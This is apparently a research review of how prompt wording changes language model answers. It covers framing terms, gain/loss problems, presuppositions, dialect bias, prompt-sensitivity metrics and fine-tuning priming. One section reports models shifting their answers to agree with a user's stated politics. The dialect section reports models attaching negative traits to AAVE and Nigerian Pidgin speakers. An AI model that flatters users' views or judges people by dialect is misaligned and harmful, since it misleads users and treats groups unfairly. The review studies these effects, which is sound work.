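Every difference was in the expected direction, but two were no longer statistically significant when the analysis allowed for the similarity of answers within a topic. These were the multiple-choice premise effects for Command A (0.37) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.34). A model's answer can shift on the scale without changing which side the model supports. Changing the terms alone changed the side in 16.9% of the pairs for the open-weight models and 4.2% for the closed ones. Individual models varied widely. In multiple choice, the rate was 20.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna but no more than 0.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5.

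Framing terms had the smallest effect when the topic was immigration, the usual example of loaded language (0.28 points), and the largest when it was the war in Gaza (1.10 points). Models' sensitivity also varied with the answer format. Of the seven open-weight models, Qwen 3.6 27B had the largest premise effect in multiple choice and the smallest in free text.

The premise results are harder to interpret than the term results. In multiple choice, the model rated its agreement with a statement, and the researchers compared different statements from the two sides. A person can agree without contradiction that immigration strains public services and that it helps the economy. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that part of the difference may therefore reflect a willingness to accept each claim rather than a change of view on policy.

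They also say their experiment can't identify where the effects come from. They suggest that models learned the political associations of terms from training text, but they did not examine any training text or compare stages of training.

### Agreement with the user

A loaded term could also affect the answer by revealing what the user thinks. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model favours answers that agree with the user. Developers often train models on people's judgements of which reply is better, and Perez and others found evidence that this can increase sycophancy. Source inference doesn't require training on such judgements, because it follows from learning to predict text.

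Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested agreement separately by putting a short biography of the user before the unchanged survey questions. Answers differed between liberal and conservative biographies by 0.83 to 1.48 points in the open-weight models, 0.68 in GPT-6 Luna and 0.61 in Claude Haiku 5.5. The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect, so these models responded mainly to the stated opinion and guessed little about politics from the rest of the biography.

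These effects are about as large as those of terms, and the experiment doesn't show that the two are independent. A model could infer from "illegal immigrants" that the user is conservative and then agree with the user. To check this, a prompt could have a user who says they are liberal quote a newspaper that writes "illegal immigrants". If the term still moved the answer towards the newspaper's side, agreement with the user could not explain the shift. Testing base models would also help, since their developers have not yet trained them to please users. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues recommend comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions.

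### Gains and losses

Psychologists have studied framing mostly through choices that involve risk. Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1981 that people tend to prefer a sure outcome when a problem describes the options in terms of lives saved, but a gamble when it describes the same options in terms of deaths. In 2022, Jones and Steinhardt used human biases like this one to look for errors in Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, and found that its mistakes depended on how the prompt framed the task. In 2023, Binz and Schulz tested GPT-3 on classic problems from psychology and found a framing effect.

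Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, wrote four problems about a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each offered a choice between a sure option that saved a third of what was at risk and a gamble that saved either everything or nothing. The researchers worded every problem both as a gain and as a loss. In some runs, the model could first read up to four of seven cards with details such as costs and side effects. The table shows how often models chose the sure option.

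| Model | No cards: gain / loss | Gap (points) | Up to four cards: gain / loss | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 62 | 100% / 96% | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 41 | 100% / 94% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 98% / 92% | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 69 | 100% / 90% | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 | 99% / 68% | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 100% / 34% | 66 |

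Without cards, all six models showed a large effect in the same direction as people do. With four cards, the effect almost disappeared in GPT-4.1 but stayed as strong in GPT-4o-mini.

The cards mostly gave reasons against the gamble, so the results don't establish that information protects some models from framing. With gain wording, GPT-4.1 already chose the certain option every time, so these reasons could only raise how often it chose that option with loss wording, which would shrink the gap even if the model was still as sensitive to the wording. Chandramouli and Gernand point out this bias in the cards, and also that the prompt had a different format when cards were available. The problems also use the same numbers as Tversky and Kahneman's, which appear in many textbooks, so a model might be repeating a published result about people.

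Effects were smaller when models gave advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models whether someone should take a step such as starting a treatment or making an investment. The prompt gave either the chance of success, such as 60%, or the matching chance of failure, 40%, and the model answered yes, no or uncertain. The answer changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases but switched directly between yes and no in only 0.63%. In 92% of the changes, the answer moved from "yes" to "uncertain" or from "uncertain" to "no" when the prompt mentioned failure, so this wording made the advice more cautious.

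The share of changed answers ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. In a smaller test with three models, answers to the two wordings differed much more often than repeated answers to the same wording, so random variation between runs can't explain the effect. The wording mattered most when success was unlikely. After loss wording, models rated the proposed step 0.54 points riskier on a five-point scale when the chance of success was 20%, but only 0.11 points riskier when it was 80%.

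Other experiments found little or no effect. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people choices between uncertain payoffs. Reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, were largely insensitive to whether the payoffs were gains or losses, while conversational models were more sensitive than people. In pairs of open models from the same family, those trained for mathematical reasoning usually behaved like the other reasoning models. This suggests that training, and not just model family, caused the difference.

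The result may be weaker evidence about wording than it seems. Ge and colleagues' consistency measure gives full marks to a model that makes opposite choices in the gain and loss versions. That is appropriate when winning $100 becomes losing $100, because the outcome itself changes, but not when the two versions describe the same outcome. The result also doesn't hold for every task. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the reasoning models Ge and colleagues tested, changed its advice in 32.6% of cases in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

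Wording can also change a model's probabilities without changing its choices. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev, which returns a choice and a probability for each option. In a rewritten version of the classic problem, Jev chose the certain outcome in all 1,000 runs, whatever the wording. But the loss wording lowered the probability of the risky option by an average of 10.67 percentage points, whereas it makes people more likely to choose that option.

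### Questions that presuppose an answer

Certain words and constructions, which linguists call triggers, signal that a sentence presupposes something, or takes it for granted. "Why" and "stop" are both triggers. "Has the minister stopped taking bribes?", for example, assumes that the minister took them. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) explains that presuppositions make communication efficient but become a risk when they are false. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) describes a 2024 study of health questions in which models agreed with a claim more often when the question presupposed it more strongly, even if the claim was false.

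A model asked "Why did the new law reduce crime?" may accept that it did, because articles that ask such a question usually go on to explain the reduction. Joshi and colleagues found a hint that models detect such cues early. They used the internal activity of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, before it began its answer to predict whether the answer would be truthful, and did somewhat better than chance. They suggest this activity reflects the question's style or its false presuppositions.

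In *FramingQA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) distinguish this effect from sycophancy. In their account, the model reasons from an assumption built into the question, without any social pressure to agree. They tested nine open models on legal, medical, financial and robotics tasks. In one legal case, a user wants to sue a national chain whose local shop has closed, and the correct category is "courts". The researchers used many wordings to ask the models whether this was a courts question or a consumer question. Some wordings began with a selective but true premise, such as the user's dissatisfaction with the shop.

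They also reversed each question, as in "This is not a courts question, correct?" In the example they print, when the questions had no premise, the model answered yes to both the plain and the reversed form, for both categories. These answers contradict each other, so the model wasn't reasoning consistently from any assumption. It seems to have had a tendency to say yes, which would also inflate the apparent effect of presuppositions in a study without reversed questions. But it answered no to the reversed questions when a premise came after the claim, as in "based on the user asking how to file the action".

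Kim and colleagues report that models can have high average accuracy and yet almost never answer every version of a case correctly. The strict scoring partly explains this, because each legal, medical or financial case has at least 54 yes-or-no versions. A model that got each version right 95% of the time, with errors falling at random, would answer all 54 correctly in only about 6% of cases. Near-zero scores therefore don't mean that the framing usually changes the answer.

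### Dialect

Dialect can affect how a model judges a speaker even when the meaning stays the same. Hofmann and others showed this in 2024 with matched texts in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and Standard American English. They placed each text in a sentence such as "A person who says ... is" and measured the probabilities of adjectives that could come next. Models linked AAVE more strongly with negative adjectives such as "lazy". When the prompt named the speaker's race instead, the adjectives were more favourable. Training on human feedback widened this difference, and larger models were no less biased against the dialect.

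This difference limits how much source inference can explain. If a model only inferred the speaker's race from the dialect and judged the speaker accordingly, naming the race should have had the same effect. Human feedback may have taught models to speak well of named groups without changing how they respond to dialect. Alternatively, the dialect may signal something besides race, such as low social prestige.

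Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tried to separate race from prestige by adding two Nigerian varieties. Nigerian Standard English is the language of schools and institutions, while many people look down on Nigerian Pidgin as "broken English". The researchers gave ten open-weight models 260 sentences in all four varieties, in prompts about a prospective tenant, neighbour or roommate. For each adjective, they calculated

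q = score(adjective | dialect) − score(adjective | Standard American English)

The score is the log-probability of the adjective, adjusted for its length, so a positive q for "risky" means the dialect makes the word more probable.

African American Vernacular English and Nigerian Pidgin had more negative associations than Standard American English in every model, and Pidgin had the most negative overall. Nigerian Standard English had more favorable associations than Standard American English for tenants, but not for closer relationships. Speakers of the two Nigerian varieties share a national and racial identity, so identity alone can't explain the difference in associations. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, which may exaggerate features that models associate with these varieties, even though two native speakers checked them.

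Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The tweets in each pair had the same meaning and differed only in dialect. The models rated the versions in African American Vernacular English less favourably, and the difference grew when both versions appeared together. One reason may be that a request to compare two such tweets seems to call for a judgement based on dialect.

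Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect made the bias worse, which appears to contradict Hofmann's finding. But their prompts named the dialect and asked about the tweet, while Hofmann and others named the speaker's race. A model trained to avoid insulting a racial group may not apply that training to the name of a dialect.

These studies assume that models learned the prejudice from their training text, but they don't trace it there. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that AAVE makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major data sets, and that the models developers use to score replies during training tend to give it lower scores. Scarcity could explain why a model handles the dialect badly, but not why it produces "lazy" rather than some other adjective. To explain the word choice, researchers would need to find the texts that link the dialect with the adjective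 and train models without them. The experiments on risky choices and political terms don't trace their effects to training text either. Only the studies that controlled the training text can attribute an effect to it. These are the studies by Xie, Joshi, Gao and their colleagues and the work on artificial languages, and none of them tested loaded terms or dialects.

### When wording carries real information

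Some frames should change the answer. "Illegal immigrants" and "undocumented migrants" refer to the same people but describe them differently, and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues don't claim that such terms are strict synonyms. A model asked to continue an article or draft a speech should also follow the prompt's wording, because the user presumably wants the text to keep the same voice. There is less reason for the wording to change the answer to a direct question about policy, since the term changes neither the people nor the proposal.

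The gain and loss versions of a risky choice may not be equivalent, even in their numbers. "200 people are saved for certain" leaves out what happens to the other 400, and "400 people will die for certain" leaves open whether the remaining 200 survive. A reader who takes each number as a minimum has a good reason to prefer the certain option in the gain version and to avoid it in the loss version. Zhang and colleagues' prompts leave less room for this reading, because a 60% chance of success is exactly a 40% chance of not succeeding.

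Someone who mentions the chance of failure may be worried about something they haven't said, and a cautious answer would take this into account. An experimenter could remove this hint by telling the model that a coin toss decided the wording. If the advice still changed with the wording, the writer's possible reasons could no longer justify the change.

Dialect also carries information, mostly about where and with whom a speaker grew up. A model can reasonably use this to choose the style of its reply, but it should not become more likely to describe a tenant as "risky". The sentences mean the same thing in each dialect, and the dialect adds no evidence about whether the tenant will pay the rent.

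## Prompt sensitivity and its measurement

Rewording a question can change a model's answer even when the new wording has no slant and adds no information. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 which of two words was longer. It was right 4% of the time, but 70% of the time when they put quotation marks around the two words.

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's output or score changes when someone rewords a prompt without changing the request. The term applies whatever the cause. Learned associations are one possible cause, but the size of the effect also depends on how researchers measure it.

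### Spread, variation and rankings

The simplest measure is the spread between the best and worst versions of a prompt:

spread = highest accuracy with any version − lowest accuracy with any version

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how formatting affects performance. They kept the words of each prompt and changed details such as capital letters, spacing, and whether the options were labelled (A) or [A]. Across 53 tasks, with ten random formats for each, the median spread in performance was 7.5 percentage points. The largest spread they report is 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. The median is a better guide to the usual effect of changing the format, though people often quote the larger figure.

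The spread between the highest and lowest scores can only grow as researchers try more formats. If scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, the expected spread would be about 15 points for 10 formats and 20 for 30. Spreads from studies with different numbers of formats are therefore not directly comparable. The standard deviation avoids most of this problem because it uses every score, not just the two extremes.

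Mizrahi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase task instructions, removed the faulty paraphrases by hand, and tested 20 models on 39 tasks, for a total of more than 6.5 million test items. Some one-word changes had large effects. Flan-T5-XL, a model with 3 billion weights, succeeded 19% of the time when asked for a word that "excludes" a certain letter and 81% when asked for one that "lacks" it. For the smaller Flan-T5-large, the same change lowered accuracy from 54% to 12%.

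Some researchers argue that the right way to summarize a model's scores across different prompt wordings depends on who needs the summary. A company that builds one fixed prompt into its product can choose the best wording, so it needs to know the highest score. If users write their own prompts, the average matters more. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct 7B scored 74% with its best instruction but only 17% on average.

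Rewording can also change which model comes out ahead. Kendall's tau compares two rankings by looking at every pair of models:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If one wording ranks three models A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B, the rankings agree on two pairs of models and disagree on one, so Kendall's tau is 1/3. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. In 15 of 25 tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues found two paraphrases whose rankings had a negative tau. These were the most extreme pairs, and 175 paraphrases make 15,225 pairs, so the result is less surprising than it seems. Kendall's W measures agreement across all the paraphrases on a scale from 0 to 1. It was between 0.27 and 0.54 for ten simple word tasks and between 0.63 and 0.87 for fifteen harder ones.

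### Figures from 2025 and 2026

Prompts often contain worked examples, with a separator between them. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, tried 30 punctuation marks and other symbols as the separator. The table shows how much scores varied on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Model | Spread (points) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 |
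| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 |

The choice of separator between examples could put any of the open models compared in first place. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, but scored 33.0%, more than four standard deviations below its average, when the separator was a question mark.

Studies from 2026 also find sensitivity, though the results vary with the task. *AlienBench* (2026), which scores how original a model's inventions are, gave each model six wordings of the benchmark's prompt. Correlations between the rankings from each pair of wordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. One wording also asked how the invented creature lives, and this extra request may explain some of the disagreement. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged whether 1,000 tasks were exposed to automation. Three rewordings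 of its instructions each left 84.3% to 88.7% of these judgements unchanged. Some of the changes might also have appeared if the researchers had repeated the original prompt.

*FormInv* (2026) tested nine models on paraphrased mathematics problems, including the reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. When the paraphrases changed the order of a comparison, GPT-4o tied for first place and Claude Sonnet came seventh. When they spelled out definitions, GPT-4o came seventh and Claude Sonnet third. The smallest groups had only 24 and 26 problems, so a few answers could change the rankings.

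By contrast, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no reliable change in four models' average behaviour across 262 paraphrased prompts. The models had to make choices such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first.

### Stable averages and changed answers

An average can stay the same even if many individual answers change. Suppose a model answers two questions, each worded in two ways:

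| | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | right | wrong |
| Question 2 | wrong | right |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |

The spread is zero, even though the wording determined every answer. Statisticians call this an interaction between wording and question, because the better wording depends on the question.

Such interactions are common. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) tested four models from two families and found that the interaction accounted for 54% of the variability in results on individual questions. It exceeded 70% on some tasks, including one that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. A single wording was rarely the best or the worst for every question. Even with the wording that scores highest on average, a model will therefore get some questions wrong that it would have got right with another wording.

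### Do scoring methods exaggerate sensitivity?

Hua and others argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. A program that looks for an exact phrase will mark a correct answer wrong if a new prompt leads the model to express it differently. For multiple-choice questions, many researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options instead of reading its answer, and these probabilities can change with the format.

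Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. They scored the answers with the usual automatic method and also with a language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the usual method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper also reports that Gemma 2's scores varied by 17 points with the judge, but twelve scores with such a small standard deviation can't differ by that much.

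Model rankings became more consistent too. The table shows the average correlation between the rankings from different templates.

| Test | Usual scoring, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The middle column gives the fair comparison. The three added models are commercial, and if they are clearly stronger than the open models, changing the template will rarely move an open model above a commercial one. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the rankings of the four open models still agreed only moderately.

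On MATH, a set of competition problems, the usual scoring method already relied on algebra software to recognise equivalent answers, and its rankings were as consistent as the judge's (0.96 for both). Careful scoring, with or without the judge, therefore removes much of the apparent sensitivity, at least on tests with clear answers.

Some prompt sensitivity remained when human annotators checked a sample of answers for correctness. For 73% of the questions, the model was either right with all 12 prompt templates or wrong with all 12. For the other 27%, correctness depended on the template. The share of questions with consistent results was 86% on ARC-Challenge and 52% on GPQA Diamond. The models always chose the most likely token, so random sampling can't explain the differences. Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence of stability, but a user who asks a question only once may still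 get a wrong answer that a different template would have avoided.

A template that changes the probabilities of the options has caused a real change in the model's output, unlike a misread answer, even if the written answer stays the same. Such a change matters for a study of associations, though less for a user. The wording of the options also affects these probabilities. When *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scored each option by its most probable paraphrase, the scores of both correct and wrong options rose.

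Rewording the prompt of a language model used as a judge can also change the result. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used five versions of a judge's prompt to compare four models. On a reading test with objectively correct answers, the rankings had a rank correlation (tau) of only 0.18, and a model's position changed in 43.3% of comparisons. Replacing a rigid scoring program with a judge can therefore make results vary with the wording of the judge's prompt.

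### A bound on the change in probability

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) tried to explain sensitivity mathematically. Each layer of a model represents the prompt as a vector h, which is a long list of numbers. Two wordings of a question give two vectors, h₀ and h₁, and Δh is the difference between them. The gradient g measures how fast the log-probability of the correct token y changes as each number in h₀ changes.

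A first-order Taylor expansion treats the model as if it were a straight line near h₀. The change in log-probability is then approximately the gradient multiplied by the difference, number by number, and added up:

log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ g · Δh

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum can't be larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths:

|log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖

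The double bars mean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose h has two numbers, the gradient is (0.3, 0.4), and the rewording changes h by (2, 0). The lengths are 0.5 and 2, so the bound is 1. The estimated change is 0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.6, which multiplies the probability by e^0.6, or about 1.8. If the rewording instead changed h by (4, −3), the bound would rise to 2.5, but the estimated change would be 0.3 × 4 − 0.4 × 3, or 0. A large change is therefore possible when the bound is high, but not necessarily likely.

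For large changes, the formula isn't a true bound, because it leaves out the curvature of the function. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens and the correct one leads by 5 logits. The correct token then has a probability of 99.3%, and the gradient of its log-probability is only 0.0067. If a rewording changes the lead to −5, the distance is 10 and the formula gives a maximum change of 0.067, but the log-probability falls by 5 and the probability drops to 0.7%. The formula is most misleading when a rewording reverses a confident prediction, which is the case users would most want it to predict.

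Liu and Chu measured both parts of the bound, the distance between equivalent prompts and the gradient, in models with up to 4 billion weights. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but the product of the two still rose. They contrast this with an image classifier, whose middle layers move pictures of the same kind of object closer together. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive to prompt wording because the models push equivalent prompts apart.

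The comparison is weaker than it looks. The image classifier's vectors were all scaled to a length of 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. The language models' vectors can't have been scaled this way, because a distance of 70 would then be impossible. Their distance may therefore grow simply because the vectors get longer. A bound that rises from layer to layer also doesn't mean that sensitivity rises, because every layer's bound applies to the same final change in the output.

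Making the two prompts' vectors identical at one layer also consistently reduced sensitivity. This confirms, as expected, that the difference between the vectors matters. A more useful result is that within each model family, models with a higher average bound also scored higher on an existing measure of sensitivity.

Liu and Chu also used the distance to compare kinds of rewording. In Qwen1.5-4B, typing errors moved the vector furthest, followed by errors in spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by replacing one to three words with synonyms. A typing error can split a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, so an error that readers hardly notice may be a large change for the model.

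### Interactions among the words of a question

A model's answer depends on combinations of words as well as single ones. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, analysed such combinations in 50 open models. They started from the log-odds of the correct answer:

v = log [ p / (1 − p) ]

They then masked words in the question and its answer options to see how v changed. For two words, a and b, the interaction is what the pair contributes beyond the two words separately:

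I(a, b) = v(both) − v(a only) − v(b only) + v(neither)

In "He is a green hand", the last two words together mean a beginner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score for "beginner" is 0 with neither word, 0.2 with only "green", 0.1 with only "hand" and 2.3 with both. The interaction between the two words is 2.3 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0, or 2.0. Larger groups of words have similar formulas, and all the contributions add up to the original score.

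The researchers made small changes to the template around the question and checked whether the interactions between words stayed the same. When the question was which animal does not lay eggs, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" made the model switch from the correct option, "dogs", to a wrong one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, so the model had almost lost the combination that made "dogs" the right answer.

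They measured each change relative to the size of the interaction:

relative change = |I − I′| / average of |I| and |I′|

This gives 0.03 for the first interaction and 2 for the second. Any change of sign gives the maximum score of 2, however small the numbers. The average score over the larger interactions ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Most interactions were unstable even when the model gave the same answer to both versions, which is further evidence that wording can have an effect without changing the answer.

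Qin and colleagues found four things that lowered the score:

- **Fine-tuning.** Almost all instruction-tuned models were less sensitive than their base models.
- **Size.** Within a series, larger models were less sensitive.
- **Dense architecture.** Dense models use all their weights for every token. They were less sensitive than mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their subnetworks.
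- **Worked examples.** Adding examples to the prompt reduced sensitivity, and for most models the first example made the largest difference.

The result for size conflicts with other studies. On a test of common sense, Su and colleagues found a spread of 40 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 29.1 for the 8B version. Sadrieh cites a 2024 study by Cao and others in which the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly from Llama 2 7B-chat to the 70B version. But the measures differ. A more capable model can score higher with a good prompt, so its accuracy can also drop more with a bad one. Its spread in accuracy can therefore widen even if its interactions become steadier.

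All four factors mainly stabilised interactions among a few words. Interactions among many words were the least stable and hardly improved. The researchers conclude that models represent complex patterns unreliably. Some of the instability could come from the arithmetic, because the basic formula for a group of k words adds and subtracts 2^k scores. If each score has an independent random error of similar size, the typical error in the result is twice that of a single score for two words and 16 times for eight.

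The decomposition also reproduces any function's scores exactly, so the match doesn't show that a model works by combining these groups. The decomposition does show where a change in the output appears, which is informative in the example about eggs.

### How one token can redirect an answer

The bound and the interaction scores describe a single token, but most answers are much longer. A model chooses each token based on the prompt and everything it has generated so far, so once two answers differ by one token, the model is continuing from different text in each.

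Suppose that after one wording of a question, "Yes" has a probability of 50.2% and "No" has 49.8%, so their logits differ by only 0.008. If another wording raises the logit of "No" by 0.01, a program that always picks the most likely token will print "No". The rest of the answer will then probably give reasons for "No", even though the new wording barely changed the probabilities. Those reasons depend much more on the model's own first word than on the change in the prompt.

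Long answers offer many opportunities for this. If a rewording has a 1% chance of changing each token, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of 200 tokens changes is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

Two answers can reach the same conclusion even if one says "so" where the other says "therefore". A wrong number in the middle of a calculation is more serious, because later steps will use it unless the model corrects it. Reasoning before answering therefore gives a model more chances to correct itself, but also more points at which the wording can lead it to a different answer.

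Hua and colleagues' human check fits this account. GPT-4.1-mini was either right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12 on 88% of SimpleQA questions, which ask for short facts, but on only 68% of MATH problems, which need longer solutions. This is weak evidence because the tests differ in difficulty, and a model that hasn't learned a fact will be wrong with every template, which counts as consistent.

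### Missing information and irrelevant sentences

Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Substance Beats Style* that rewording the same request, which people often try when a prompt fails, usually isn't the change the prompt needs. They studied 1,749 prompts in which 80 students, who had each taken one programming course, described a function for a model to write.

To test the effect of style, the researchers replaced technical terms with other words that students use, such as "whole number" for "integer". They made 65 substitutions and tested the prompts on three models. Most substitutions had little or no effect. Those that clearly lowered success often changed the prompt's meaning. For example, "set" is a poor substitute for "list" because it is a different type of data in Python, and "print" is wrong for "return" because a function that prints a value doesn't pass it back to the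 program.

To test the role of information, experts listed the facts each description needed. For a function that totals a shopping bill, one of these facts was that the result should have two decimal places. The table shows how often code generated from each student's last prompt passed every test.

| Model | All facts present | At least one missing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 16% |
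| GPT-4o | 86% | 46% |

The test of terms is stronger than the test of missing facts, because the researchers changed the terms themselves but only observed which facts students had included. Students who left out a fact may also have written less clearly or had harder tasks. But the students' successive attempts support the conclusion. Those who got stuck mostly made small wording changes while a fact was still missing, and those who recovered usually added a fact or more detail.

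Adding text to a prompt helps only if the answer needs it. In the study of sentence entrainment described earlier, a true but unhelpful statement before a question lowered the accuracy of six open models by an average of 16.8 points. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because the statement still lowered accuracy by 8.6 points with almost all of the entrainment removed. The statement may also change what kind of question the model seems to be answering, or draw attention away from the words that matter. None of the six models was trained to reason before answering.

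### Do familiar prompts work better?

If sensitivity comes from corpus statistics, models should do better with wordings that resemble their training text. Some evidence supports this. Mizrahi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sun and others in which models did better with instructions from their training than with new paraphrases. When Mizrahi and colleagues tested four OpenAI models, the benchmark's original instructions beat the average paraphrase in 72.5% of cases. For davinci, the oldest of the four, the average advantage was 21 points.

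*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) similarly found that models scored significantly lower on paraphrased benchmark questions, though their rankings stayed fairly stable. Familiar wording could explain both results if the original questions were in all the models' training data. But benchmark writers also choose their wording carefully, and an automatic paraphrase may be less clear. As with the tests that replaced words with rarer synonyms, the lower scores could come from less familiar wording or from worse wording.

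Other results count against a general advantage for familiar prompts. Lucchetti and colleagues found no reliable gain from replacing students' unusual terms with standard ones, although the standard terms are presumably more common in writing about code. Sclar and colleagues found that a format that suits one model often doesn't suit another. If the most common formats were always the best, models trained on similar web text should mostly do best with the same ones. In the experiment by Su and colleagues, GPT-4o did best with "@" between the examples, an unusual separator.

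A wording that worked better because it was generally familiar would help with every question to a similar degree. General familiarity therefore couldn't account for the 54% of variability that Sadrieh attributes to particular combinations of wording and question. Learned associations could still contribute to that variability, because a phrase may be common in questions about one subject and rare in those about another, as with the sentence templates that models linked to subject areas.

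None of these experiments measures how much of the total sensitivity comes from the training text. To do so, researchers could take a model with public training data, count how often each wording occurs with each kind of question, and test whether the counts predict which answers change. A phrase may be both common and effective because people find it clear, so researchers would also need to compare wordings of equal clarity.

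## Cues that set off behaviour learned in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning makes it easier to trace behaviour to training text, because the added text is small and researchers can compare the model before and after. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) taught models one short text at a time. One text ended by claiming that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, the model also described sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion.

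They call this priming. In the priming tests described earlier, the effect came from a related word in the prompt, but here it comes from changed weights, and a question about any colour is enough to make the model produce the new word.

The researchers used 12 keywords, three each for colours, places, jobs and foods. Each keyword appeared in 110 texts, which ranged from true statements to randomly shuffled words, so they could compare how the same word behaved after different contexts. They trained a separate copy of the model on each text, mixed in with ordinary training data for 20 to 40 updates. Then they gave it unfinished sentences on the keyword's theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is", and calculated

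priming score = average over test sentences of [P(keyword) after training / P(keyword) before training]

As an invented example, suppose the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.01% to 1% in one sentence and from 0.02% to 0.4% in another. The ratios are 100 and 20, so the score is their average, 60, although the model would still rarely write the word. In other cases, the keyword replaced an answer the model had been confident about, such as "gray" for sand. Priming was much weaker when the test sentences were about a different theme.

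### Surprising words spread further

Sun and colleagues found that, of eight measurements taken before training, the best predictor of the priming score was the probability the model gave to the keyword at its place in the text. Texts caused very little priming unless this probability was below about one in a thousand. The pattern appeared in Google's PaLM 2 and Gemma and in Meta's Llama. In PaLM 2, three presentations of a text were enough to produce the pattern, even with 20 updates between them.

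The pattern also held among texts with the same keyword. These texts have identical probabilities before training, so ratios that look large only because of tiny denominators can't explain the result.

Sun and colleagues say they don't yet know why surprising words spread. The initial gradient on the keyword's logit is almost the same size on both sides of the threshold, at 0.9 for a word with a probability of 10% and 0.999 for one with 0.1%. But the model needs a larger total change to memorise a surprising word, and that change might also affect other sentences. Memorisation and priming did rise together over the first five updates in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma.

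The stepping-stone method, one of two tested ways to reduce priming, rewrites a text so that related words come before the keyword and make it less surprising. For a text claiming that ripe bananas are vermilion, the new version first mentions "a bright red-orange color". On the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, the method lowered the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text.

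Priming changed when the researchers changed the keyword's probability, which supports the idea that surprise causes priming. Choosing the 48 worst texts could exaggerate the improvement, since some of their scores may have been high by chance. However, simple rewording and adding the claim's logical consequences both reduced priming less than the stepping stones did, so chance probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

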